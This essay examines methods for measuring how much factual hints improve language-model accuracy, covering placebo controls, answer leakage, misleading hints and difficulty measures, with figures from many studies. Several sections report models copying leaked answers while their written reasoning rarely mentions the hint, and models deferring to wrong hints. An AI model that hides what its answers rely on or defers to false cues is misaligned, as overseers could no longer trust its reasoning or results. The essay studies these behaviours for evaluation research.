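1. Someone who hasn't seen the answers rewrites any ambiguous questions. Every run uses the rewritten versions.
2. The tester writes a real hint for each question, consisting of one fact. The placebo is a true fact of about the same length on the same topic, and a second person checks that it doesn't help with the question or mention any of the options.
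3. The tester writes five versions of the surrounding prompt, with different wording and layout. Within each version, the instructions about reasoning and answer format are the same with and without a hint.
4. The model answers each question in all five versions with no hint, with the placebo and with the real hint, which makes 6,000 answers.
5. The model also answers each question once more with no hint. The tester uses this screening run only to pick out questions that the model fails, so that the baseline for those questions comes from fresh answers.

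The results might be:

| Questions | No hint | Placebo | Real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 50% | 47% | 62% |
| The 200 that failed in the screening run | 22% | 21% | 41% |

The uplift is the difference in accuracy between the real hint and the placebo, which is 15 points, or a relative error reduction of 28% (15 out of 53). Measured against no hint, it is 12 points, or 24%. The placebo lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the 15-point gain partly reflects recovery from the harm that extra text does. The comparison with the placebo is better for learning whether the hint's content mattered, and the comparison with no hint is better for learning whether hints are worth giving. The tester should publish all three accuracies and be wary of any real hint that beats the placebo but not the plain question.

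The model got all 200 questions wrong in the screening run, so a tester who only retried them with the real hint would report that the hint removed 41% of the errors. But the model gets 22% of the questions right on a retry without any hint, as the second row shows. The real hint gains 20 points over the placebo, a relative error reduction of 25% (20 out of 79).

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a related experiment in which two language models acting as judges received a real explanation, a placebo explanation or none. GPT-4o's accuracy was 36.7% with no explanation, 40.0% with the placebo and 43.3% with the real one, so half of the apparent 6.6-point gain also appeared with the placebo. For the two judges together, the accuracies were 45.0%, 45.8% and 47.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Without the placebo condition, the explanations might have seemed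 mildly useful.

The five prompt versions show whether the uplift depends on the wording. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites a recommendation by Sclar and colleagues to report how scores vary across plausible prompt formats. In the example, the average uplift of 15 points is a fair summary if the five uplifts lie between 12 and 18, but if they range from 3 to 27, the wording matters about as much as the hint. In either case, the tester should not choose the best version after seeing the results.

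Using several versions also makes the estimate more precise. With only one version, if 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong when the real hint replaced the placebo, the 95% interval around a 15-point uplift would be about 5 points either way. That would be narrow enough to show that the hint worked, but too wide to show whether the placebo's 3-point loss was real.

A tester who can run only one control should usually choose the placebo. Each placebo run also gives the model a second attempt, so a single comparison controls for luck, prompt length and topic, as long as the placebo itself doesn't hurt performance.

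## Leaked answers and hints that mislead

A hint that gives away the answer will help a model more than any placebo, because the placebo doesn't contain the answer. Comparing the hint with a placebo therefore can't show whether the model used the supplied knowledge or copied the answer. The simplest leak is a hint that states the answer, but a hint can also give a value one step from it, such as the sum of two people's ages when the question asks for their average, or rule out the other options on a multiple-choice test.

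Leaks of this last kind are hard to spot because the hint can be a true general fact. Suppose the question is which vitamin the liver needs to make blood-clotting factors, and the options are vitamins B6, B12, C and K. The hint "The liver needs a fat-soluble vitamin to make clotting factors" doesn't name any option. But only vitamin K is fat-soluble, so a model that has learned which vitamins are fat-soluble can choose K without having learned what vitamin K does. On questions like this, the accuracy of a model that had been guessing would rise from 25% to 100%.

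If the tester changed the options to vitamins A, D, E and K, which are all fat-soluble, the same hint would leave the model guessing, with a 25% chance of being right. The uplift depends on the wrong options as well as on the hint. A tester who suspects that a hint helps by ruling out options can replace them in this way or remove them. KRUX's ingredients about R-loops and polyA tails, which separated two options from the other two, may have helped in the same way as the vitamin hint.

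### Copying without saying so

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, measured the effect of a leaked answer by itself. They gave 100 problems from each of four datasets, three in mathematics and one in logic, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The problems had no answer options. After each problem they added a line with a right or wrong answer, which was either attributed to an eminent professor or made to look like restricted data that a research assistant had forgotten to delete. For the mathematics problems, the professor's answer was sometimes an arithmetic expression with two or four operations, which the model had to evaluate.

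The "restricted" line raised GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME problems from 17.53% to 70.83%, a relative error reduction of 65%. That is far more than any model gained from KRUX's ingredients, although the line contained no mathematics beyond the answer. When the line gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 10.00%. Accuracy was 47.92% with the professor's plain statement of the right answer and 25.51% with the two-operation expression.

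GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning in steps, and a second model checked whether those steps referred to the hint. When the restricted line contained the right answer, only 3 of 96 responses mentioned it. Yet accuracy rose by 53 points, so the line must have changed about half of the answers. A tester who looked for copying by reading the reasoning would have missed nearly all of it.

A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the model relied on it, either. Gemini referred to the right two-operation expression in 78% of its AIME responses, but its accuracy rose by only 7 points.

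(Gemini's AIME results also show how format can distort uplift. The published percentages match counts that leave out responses in the wrong format. Without a hint, Gemini got 50 right out of 73 usable responses, or 68.49%. With the right answer in the restricted line, it got 49 right out of 53, or 92.45%. Accuracy appears to rise by 24 points, but the number of right answers fell by one. GPT-4o had at least 90 usable responses in every AIME condition, so this affects its results much less.)

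Newer reasoning models mention hints more often, but not reliably. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a tester who can read the thinking is much more likely to notice a leak.

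Models may be least likely to mention helpful hints, which matter most here. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), all 15 models followed a user preference without mentioning it more often when it came from a tool's output than when it was in the user's message. Agents usually get their background documents through tools, so their reasoning may be an especially poor place to look for leaks.

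### When the most useful hints are the leakiest

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* had 18 open models write sets of four hints for 1,000 science questions, and scored the hints automatically. *Information gain* measured how much more of the right answer's wording appeared in another model's response when that model had the hints. *Redundancy* measured how similar the hints in a set were. *Leakage* recorded whether the hints gave away the answer, according to a text search or a judge model.

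Across the 18 models, information gain and leakage had a correlation above 0.7. Redundancy had a correlation above 0.8 with both, probably because a model that keeps revealing the answer writes four similar hints. A tester who chose the hint writer with the highest uplift would therefore have chosen one of the worst leakers. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, produced the highest gain from a full set of prewritten hints (0.51, where 1 is the maximum), but 57% of its sets contained the exact answer. Gemma3-27B produced the lowest gain, 0.35, and only 1% of its sets contained the exact answer.

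The study also gave identical hints to 16 models from five families, so hint quality can't explain the differences in how much they gained. The Gemma-2 models gained much more than the Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. They may have started with less knowledge, made better use of the hints, or copied from them more readily. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it rewards long responses that mention several possible answers.

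### Checking for leaks

The usual checks are to search the hint for the answer, to ask a judge model, or to see whether a model can answer from the hint alone. The first two did badly when *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* compared them with the opinions of 41 people, who said whether each of 1,149 hints had given away the answer:

| Check | Share of people's reported leaks that it found | Share of its warnings that people agreed with |
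|---|---|---|
| Text search | 7.5% | 83.4% |
| Judge model | 18.3% | 26.6% |

The text search missed answers that appeared in a different word form, such as "volcanic" for "volcano". It also missed a hint that identified hydrogen only as the first element on the periodic table. In long solutions, a search can also flag leaks that aren't there, since most of the matches in the AIME and HLE solutions were coincidences.

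Some of the judge's apparent false alarms may have been correct. For the question about the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, it flagged hints that included "the primary component of bauxite, a common ore." The participant didn't report a leak, but bauxite is the main ore of aluminium, so the hint gives the answer to anyone who knows that, as most language models do. People's reports of leaks are therefore an imperfect standard for hints meant for models.

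A tester can check whether a model can answer from the hint alone by hiding the question and showing only the hint and the options. If the model chooses the right option more often than it does from the options alone, the hint points towards that option. This check would detect the problem with the vitamin hint but would probably miss the sum of two ages, because the model can't use the sum without seeing that the question is about an average.

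It would also flag some legitimate hints. The hint "The liver needs vitamin K to make clotting factors" supplies the knowledge that the model lacks, but it is also the answer. For questions of simple recall, no check can separate a legitimate hint from a leaked answer. The tester needs questions that still require some reasoning after the model has the fact, like the one about the heavy-water ice cube.

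A person and a model checking for leaked answers together can catch more than either would alone. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can tell where a street photograph was taken. A person and a model independently inspected the candidate photographs, nine of which had map coordinates printed on them. The model flagged six, and the person excluded eight, one of them only because the model had flagged it. Both missed the ninth, but it never entered the test.

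### Hints that lower the score

Accurate, well-meant hints can make a model perform worse. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models on office tasks for the AI company Kamiwaza. After studying how models failed at two database tasks, Roig wrote an easier version of each that told the model to look up the database's structure first and gave a confusing column a clearer name. On the task that asked for a single number, the average score across models rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30.

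The other task asked for six facts, and its easier version also explained that zero could be a valid answer. The average rose only from 5.8 to 7.3 out of 30. The combined success rate of the best model overall, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, fell from 69.8% to 57.5% in two sets of 240 attempts, a 41% relative increase in its error rate.

Roig attributes the fall to two changes in the model's behaviour. Without the hints, it usually copied values such as "active" exactly from the instructions, but with them it more often wrote "Active", apparently on the assumption that databases capitalise such values. It also stopped checking samples of the real data, which it had done in 15 of the 480 original attempts, succeeding in 14. The total fall was 59 successes, so losing those 14 would explain less than a quarter of it, and capitalisation probably mattered more. The easier version included both the new column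 name and the added instructions, and either could just as easily have caused the change in capitalisation.

Irrelevant text harms performance more consistently. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a *red herring*, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The red herrings were typically 37 words long, in problems of about 226 words. They lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

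The wrong answers were not easy to recognise, because when the models had to explain themselves, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often with the red herring (84.6% of responses) as without it (85.9%). Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those they rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because the models failed many of the hardest problems even without the red herring, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

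Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, since models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But that conclusion depends on measuring the loss in points. The reasoning models lost 17% of their right answers, while the others lost 31%. Whether or not reasoning helps, background text in a hint test usually contains sentences that the question doesn't need, so the measured uplift may be lower than the useful sentences alone would produce.

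Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of helpful, misleading and unrelated hints in *Give me a hint*, testing 11 models on 700 problems from the MATH dataset. Average accuracy was 53.6% without hints, 56.2% with helpful hints, 46.7% with deliberately misleading ones, and 46.3% with unrelated ones, which were written for other problems. The unrelated hints lowered accuracy about as much as the misleading ones, so a hint doesn't have to be false to do harm.

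The averages combine very different results from different kinds of model. Base models lost 2.8 points even with helpful hints and 25.1 with unrelated ones. The two commercial models gained 5.0 points from helpful hints but also 2.4 from unrelated ones, so about half of their gain may not have come from the hints' content.

Hints for questions about images can mislead in a similar way. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 cases in which a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one. The most common problem was that the hint directed the model's attention to a prominent but irrelevant object. Only six of the hints contained invented details.

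### Uplift as deference

A model that follows every hint will do very well when the hints are correct and very badly when they are wrong. Suppose a model adopts a hint's answer with probability *d* and otherwise answers as it would have without the hint. Correct hints then have the same effect as the control that revealed answers at random, so the relative error reduction is *d*. Its uplift measures only how often it defers to the hint. Wrong hints would remove the same share, *d*, of its correct answers.

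Real models are more selective, but deference still has a large effect on their scores. These are Marioriyad and colleagues' results on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkward numbers:

| Added line | GPT-4o, right hint | GPT-4o, wrong hint | Gemini, right hint | Gemini, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor states the answer | 74.0% | 72.7% | 89.4% | 44.9% |
| Professor gives a four-operation expression | 71.0% | 40.0% | 84.7% | 29.8% |
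| "Restricted" answer | 77.0% | 68.0% | 87.1% | 73.9% |

Without hints, GPT-4o scored 67.7% and Gemini 68.0%. When the professor stated the right answer, the relative error reduction was 20% for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini. The results with wrong hints suggest that Gemini gained more because it was much more willing to believe the professor. The right-answer results alone could also mean that Gemini lacked more knowledge or was better at using it.

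Gemini followed the professor's right answers more often than the wrong ones. The right answers removed 67% of its errors, while the wrong ones removed only 34% of its right answers. This fits with *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which found that models adopt a suggestion more often when their own answer would have been wrong. GPT-4o ignored most of the professor's wrong answers, but its score fell 28 points when the professor gave a wrong expression. A model's deference therefore depends on the form of the hint, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from every other result.

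A model can rely too much on a hint even when the hint is true. Zhang and Wang gave five models a true but imprecise hint that a photograph came from near a named place. When the image contained few clues, the models mostly repeated the hint, so the typical answer was exactly as far from the true location as the named place was. One of the five was less accurate with the hint than without it when the image contained useful clues.

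#### Reporting right and wrong hints side by side

Testers can reveal deference by giving each model right and wrong hints in the same form and publishing both results next to the baseline. Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without hints | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with right hints | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy with wrong hints | 10% | 45% |
| Errors that right hints correct | 90% | 60% |
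| Right answers that wrong hints spoil | 80% | 10% |

Model A has the higher uplift, but Model B is better at telling good hints from bad. If more than 30% of the hints were wrong, Model B would also be more accurate overall.

Researchers in related fields already report pairs of figures like these. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects without giving new information, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports how often people accept right and wrong advice from AI. It also uses *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong (*d*′) from a general tendency to accept advice. To calculate *d*′, one converts both acceptance rates to standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracts the value for wrong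 advice from the value for right advice. Treating the last two rows of the table as acceptance rates gives a *d*′ of 0.4 for Model A and 1.5 for Model B.

The no-hint baseline still matters, because the gap between right and wrong hints can come entirely from wrong hints lowering accuracy. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), a Qwen3 model judged images with hints about the roles of the things shown. It was 4.95 points more accurate when the hints gave the roles correctly than when they swapped them. But compared with no hint, accuracy fell by 0.72 points with the correct hints and by 5.66 points with the swapped ones.

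Testers who use wrong hints should count how many wrong answers match the one that the hint suggested, since the others may come from distraction. They can best judge deference on questions that the model reliably gets right without help, because a model that can't answer correctly without help has little basis for rejecting a plausible falsehood. Sometimes the user wants deference. For example, an agent that calculates a product's cost should use the company's own figure for overheads, even if it would otherwise have used a different one.

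## How uplift compares with other measures of difficulty and capability

To measure difficulty, uplift would have to agree with some other sign that questions are hard, such as how often people or other models fail them. It would also have to add information to baseline accuracy, which already measures difficulty and takes one run instead of two. If a model scores 40% on one dataset and 80% on another, those scores are enough to show which is harder for it. Uplift is useful if it predicts some further difference between datasets with the same baseline. Ferrara's count of hints was similarly useful for kindergarten children, since it predicted improvement that IQ and background knowledge didn't.

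No published study appears to have correlated uplift from supplied facts with human failure rates or with a general index of model capability. Two studies come fairly close, one using definitions as hints and the other using worked examples. The rest of the evidence is about other measures and is only indirectly relevant to uplift.

Uplift is zero on both the easiest and the hardest questions, so it could rise and then fall as questions get harder. In that case, it would have little overall correlation with difficulty, even if it measured something real.

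### Circularity

Bad luck in the baseline runs lowers the baseline and so raises uplift. Suppose a hint is useless and a model has a 50% chance on every question with or without it. A tester asks each question four times without the hint and four times with it. Where the model happened to get only one of the four baseline answers right, uplift will average +25 points. Where it got three right, uplift will average −25 points. Over many questions, baseline accuracy and uplift will have a correlation of about −0.71, although the questions are equally hard and the hint does nothing. (The exact figure is −1/√2, which applies whenever the two scores vary independently and by the same amount.)

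Relative error reduction has the same problem. In this example it would be about +33% after the unlucky baseline and −100% after the lucky one.

Measuring difficulty on separate baseline runs prevents the same chance errors from affecting both difficulty and uplift, but gains can still depend on the true starting level, as physics teachers found with normalised gain. To find out what uplift adds beyond the baseline score, testers should therefore compare questions with similar baselines.

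### Missing definitions

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, compared a baseline score with the change that a hint produces. Their multiple-choice questions depend on a special meaning that a document defines elsewhere. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and the question is whether a distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when given the definition. Other questions came from an invented vocabulary, Reddit glossaries and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

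On the invented vocabulary, supplying definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on 761 questions from 69.9% to 96.6%, which cut its error rate by 89%. Definitions that the model wrote from its own knowledge raised accuracy only to 70.8%, because they corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong. In the contracts, the real definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 wrong answers and making 83 right answers wrong.

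Wu and Xiao then asked whether a small model could predict which questions larger models would fail without the definition. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model assign a probability to each option, and used the answer key to look up the probability of the right one. If this is *p*₀ without the definition and *p*₁ with it, their two scores are:

- baseline score: *R* = 1 − *p*₀
- change score: Δ*p* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

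They measured prediction by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen question from the group to be detected scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how well each score predicted the larger models' errors, and then how well it predicted which of those errors the definition would fix:

| Questions and larger model | Errors, from *R* | Errors, from Δ*p* | Fixes, from *R* | Fixes, from Δ*p* |
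|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.848 | 0.745 | 0.445 | 0.983 |
| Invented words, GPT-6-astra | 0.809 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.962 |
| Contracts, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.815 | 0.464 | 0.462 | 0.712 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.808 | 0.520 | 0.453 | 0.858 |
| Reddit, GPT-6-astra | 0.720 | 0.429 | 0.554 | 0.812 |
| Exchange, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.809 | 0.458 | 0.501 | 0.863 |
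| Exchange, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.792 | 0.380 | 0.568 | 0.794 |
| Exchange, GPT-6-astra | 0.764 | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.846 |

The baseline score predicted errors better than the change score in all eight rows. In five of them, the change score did worse than guessing, meaning the larger models tended to fail questions on which the definition had helped the small model less. The definition raised the small model's average probability for the right answer by 3 points, to 33%, on the exchange questions that GPT-6-astra failed, and by 14 points, to 65%, on those it got right.

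The two scores aren't independent, because both contain *p*₀. As a rough correction, Wu and Xiao compared only questions with similar values of *R*. The change score then fell below 0.5 in all eight rows, ranging from 0.27 to 0.49. When *p*₀ is fixed, ranking questions by the change is the same as ranking them by *p*₁, so the useful new information from the second run was the hinted score itself. Testers looking for hard questions may learn more from what a model still gets wrong with the hint than from how much it gained.

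The results in the last two columns are much better for uplift. Among questions that a larger model had failed, the small model's gain predicted fairly well which ones the larger model would get right once given the definition, while the small model's baseline score was almost useless. Word overlap explains some of this, since on the invented vocabulary, choosing the option that shared the most words with the definition gave the right answer 69% of the time. But the change score still reached 0.95 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the remaining questions. Although the small model's uplift was a poor guide to how hard a question was, it was a good guide to whether that particular hint would help another model.

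Wu and Xiao say that *R* reflects general difficulty and not only missing definitions. Their main evidence is that *R* also predicted errors on invented-vocabulary questions about words used in their ordinary sense. The AUROC was 0.921 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.846 for GPT-6-astra, but these figures rest on only 21 and 6 errors. The larger models also tended to fail the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

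"General difficulty" could partly reflect wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong, and giving them a definition may not help. One of the two researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 to be invalid or not properly supported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but nobody has checked most of the other keys.

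Wu and Xiao also came closer to testing whether uplift measures missing knowledge. They used software that compares the meanings of texts to calculate how different each real definition was from the one a model would have given, then correlated that distance with the share of a term's questions that the real definition fixed. The correlation was 0.45 for the invented vocabulary, 0.18 for Reddit and −0.09 for the exchange. It was clear only for the invented vocabulary, where the researchers had given familiar words new meanings. However, a single distance between two short texts is a crude measure of what a model doesn't know.

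### Human failure rates

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) argue that a measure of difficulty should come from outside the models being tested. They collected 664 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of these, an educational broadcaster had published the share of students who got the problem wrong, based on hundreds of thousands of test-takers.

They object that measures derived from models are circular. For example, how much the models disagreed about each problem accounted for 79% of the variation in average accuracy when the models answered without reasoning. But if a share *p* of the models is right, disagreement is roughly *p*(1 − *p*), so they were partly predicting accuracy from itself. When they took disagreement and accuracy from different runs, one with reasoning and one without, the share fell to between 47% and 60%.

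Human error rates avoid this problem but predict much less. They accounted for 27% of the variation in accuracy without reasoning and 18% with it, compared with 15% and 5% for the points that examiners assigned to each problem. The human error rate is the only measure external to the models that is based on how anyone performed. Park and colleagues call it the only signal external to every model they tested, which is slightly too strong because examiners' points and problem length are external too. The comparison with the models is also imperfect, because 203 of the 339 problems were multiple-choice for the students and open-ended for the models.

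The study didn't test hints, but it did test another kind of help, which was letting models reason at length. This table adds the relative error reduction to the published accuracies:

| Students who got the problem wrong | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Gain in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 45.7% → 83.0% | 37.3 | 69% |
| 51–75% | 32.5% → 69.7% | 37.2 | 55% |
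| 76% or more | 25.3% → 58.6% | 33.3 | 45% |

Reasoning removed a smaller share of the models' errors on problems that students found harder. If hints worked the same way, low uplift would indicate a hard problem. Hints may well work differently, but the same 339 problems would be good for testing this.

*Puzzling-Bench* includes hints written by people but no human failure rates, and it doesn't test whether uplift is larger on puzzles that people find harder. Its results suggest that people add hints to puzzles that are also hard for models. With the hints removed, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44.7% of the hinted puzzles, compared with 79.9% of those that never had hints.

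### Item response theory and the errors of one model

*Item response theory* jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from a table of which questions each test-taker answered correctly. Its simplest form is the logistic regression described earlier without the hint term.

Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted this model to the answers of 5,000 language models on GSM8K and thousands on two other reasoning datasets. They used so many because one language model's errors may reflect its own weaknesses rather than the difficulty of the questions. Uplift measured on a single language model has the same problem. If a hint about isotopes helps a lot, the question may require rare knowledge, or the language model may just be bad at chemistry.

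Pooling results across models removes their individual quirks but leaves faults in the questions. On GSM8K, a flawed reference answer was one of the strongest signs of difficulty. It lowered the odds of a correct mark by a factor of about 40, though only two of the 200 test questions had one. The other leading signs were features such as long chains of intermediate results and the need to set up an equation. Supplying a fact would probably help little with such problems, so uplift could disagree with item response theory and still be a sound measure of how much *knowledge* a question demands.

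Cui and colleagues also tested their explanations by editing questions. When they added a feature that they thought made GSM8K problems hard, average accuracy fell by 15.3 points, and when they removed one, it rose by 32.2 points. A tester could check uplift in a similar way by writing pairs of questions that require the same reasoning, where only one of each pair also requires an obscure fact, and seeing whether uplift is larger on that one.

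#### Adding help to the model

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, gave item response theory a separate term for help. Eight Llama models answered GSM8K problems, and questions about whether a text was for or against something, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The fitted model was, in effect:

log-odds = how easily the model solves the question unaided + gain from the examples

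On GSM8K, the correlation between the two terms ranged from +0.07 to +0.53, so models tended to gain somewhat more on problems they already found easier. On the questions about opinions, the correlation was negative, so models gained more on harder questions. Because its relationship with difficulty changes sign between datasets, uplift can't serve as a general measure of difficulty.

The gain term added some information. For predicting which GSM8K problems the models would solve with the examples, it raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.821. For the opinion questions, the AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.662. But the version with the gain term was also trained on answers given with help, while the version without it was trained only on unaided answers.

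The test has other weaknesses as a guide to hint uplift. Worked examples show a method more than they supply facts. Cui and Sachan used the correct answer to select the examples that helped most, so the reported gains are best-case. They also estimated both terms together, so overestimating one can lower the estimate of the other.

Models also differed more in which questions they gained on than in which they could solve unaided. On GSM8K, the sets of questions that two models solved unaided overlapped, on average, by 84% of the smaller set. For questions solved only with help, the average overlap was 58%. Small sets overlap less by chance, which could explain part of the difference, but the lower overlap is still a reason not to treat one model's uplift as a property of the question.

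Counting the hints a model needs would avoid subtracting a baseline, but the count is hard to measure reliably. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasing amounts of a worked chain of reasoning. On 68 to 75% of problems, models succeeded with one amount but failed with a larger one. Some of these reversals may be luck, since a model with an 80% chance of success at each of ten hint levels would fail at least one of them about nine times in ten. Either way, a single pass through the levels won't reliably find the smallest sufficient hint.

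### Ratings and reasoning length

A tester could also ask a model how hard a question is. Cui and colleagues gave two strong models ten examples with known difficulties and had them rate the difficulty of new questions. On GSM8K, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings accounted for about 35% of the variation in difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 5's for only 4%. On Winogrande, a set of questions about what a missing word refers to, Gemini's ratings were less accurate than giving every question the average rating.

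Models may contain better information about difficulty than their ratings suggest. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of 60 models. On problems from an American mathematics competition, the probes' estimates correlated at about 0.88 with human-based difficulty labels. Probes were much less accurate at estimating difficulty derived from models' performance. When they trained a small mathematics model further, the probe for human-based difficulty improved along with the model's accuracy, while the probe for performance-based difficulty got worse.

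The length of a model's reasoning is easy to measure and doesn't require an answer key. In Park and colleagues' study, it correlated with human error rates at 0.59, and models wrote about 100 more tokens for each extra percentage point of students who failed. But length also depends on whether the prompt asks the model to be brief.

### Checking that a measure is stable

In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) combine accuracy and reasoning length in one score. A model writes up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers cut this off at a series of points from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask for an answer at each. They plot accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens. The score is the share of the graph above the curve, so it is 0 if the model is always right from the first cut-off and 1 if it is never right.

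This isn't a test of uplift, but it is a useful example of how to check a difficulty measure. Five open models attempted twelve kinds of algorithmic problem, such as sorting a list, at various sizes. Wu and colleagues checked whether different models, and the same model under six versions of the prompt, ranked the problems alike. These are the average values of Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order:

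| Measure | Between models | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Complexity | 0.664 | 0.847 |
| Highest accuracy at any length | 0.662 | 0.792 |
| Reasoning length | 0.650 | 0.761 |

The new score was more stable across prompts but had practically no advantage over plain accuracy across models. It was less stable (0.754) when the prompt asked for lists with one item per line. On nine tasks based on real rules, such as airline baggage fees, models agreed clearly more on the new score (0.877) than on highest accuracy (0.668).

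A measure can rank questions the same way every time without being valid, as alphabetical order would. On 200 problems from a dataset called DeepMath, the uplift score had almost no correlation with the dataset's difficulty labels, which GPT-4o assigned using guidelines meant to approximate human difficulty. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty for humans differs from difficulty for models, but because a model assigned the labels, the result is little evidence of what people find hard.

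The equivalent check for uplift would be to measure it on a dozen datasets, using several models, prompt wordings and hint writers, and report how often the datasets ranked in the same order. KRUX did part of this, and the order of its two exams changed depending on which model extracted the hints. Any larger test should also compare uplift with baseline accuracy, because in Wu and colleagues' test plain accuracy was almost as consistent between models as a much more elaborate score.
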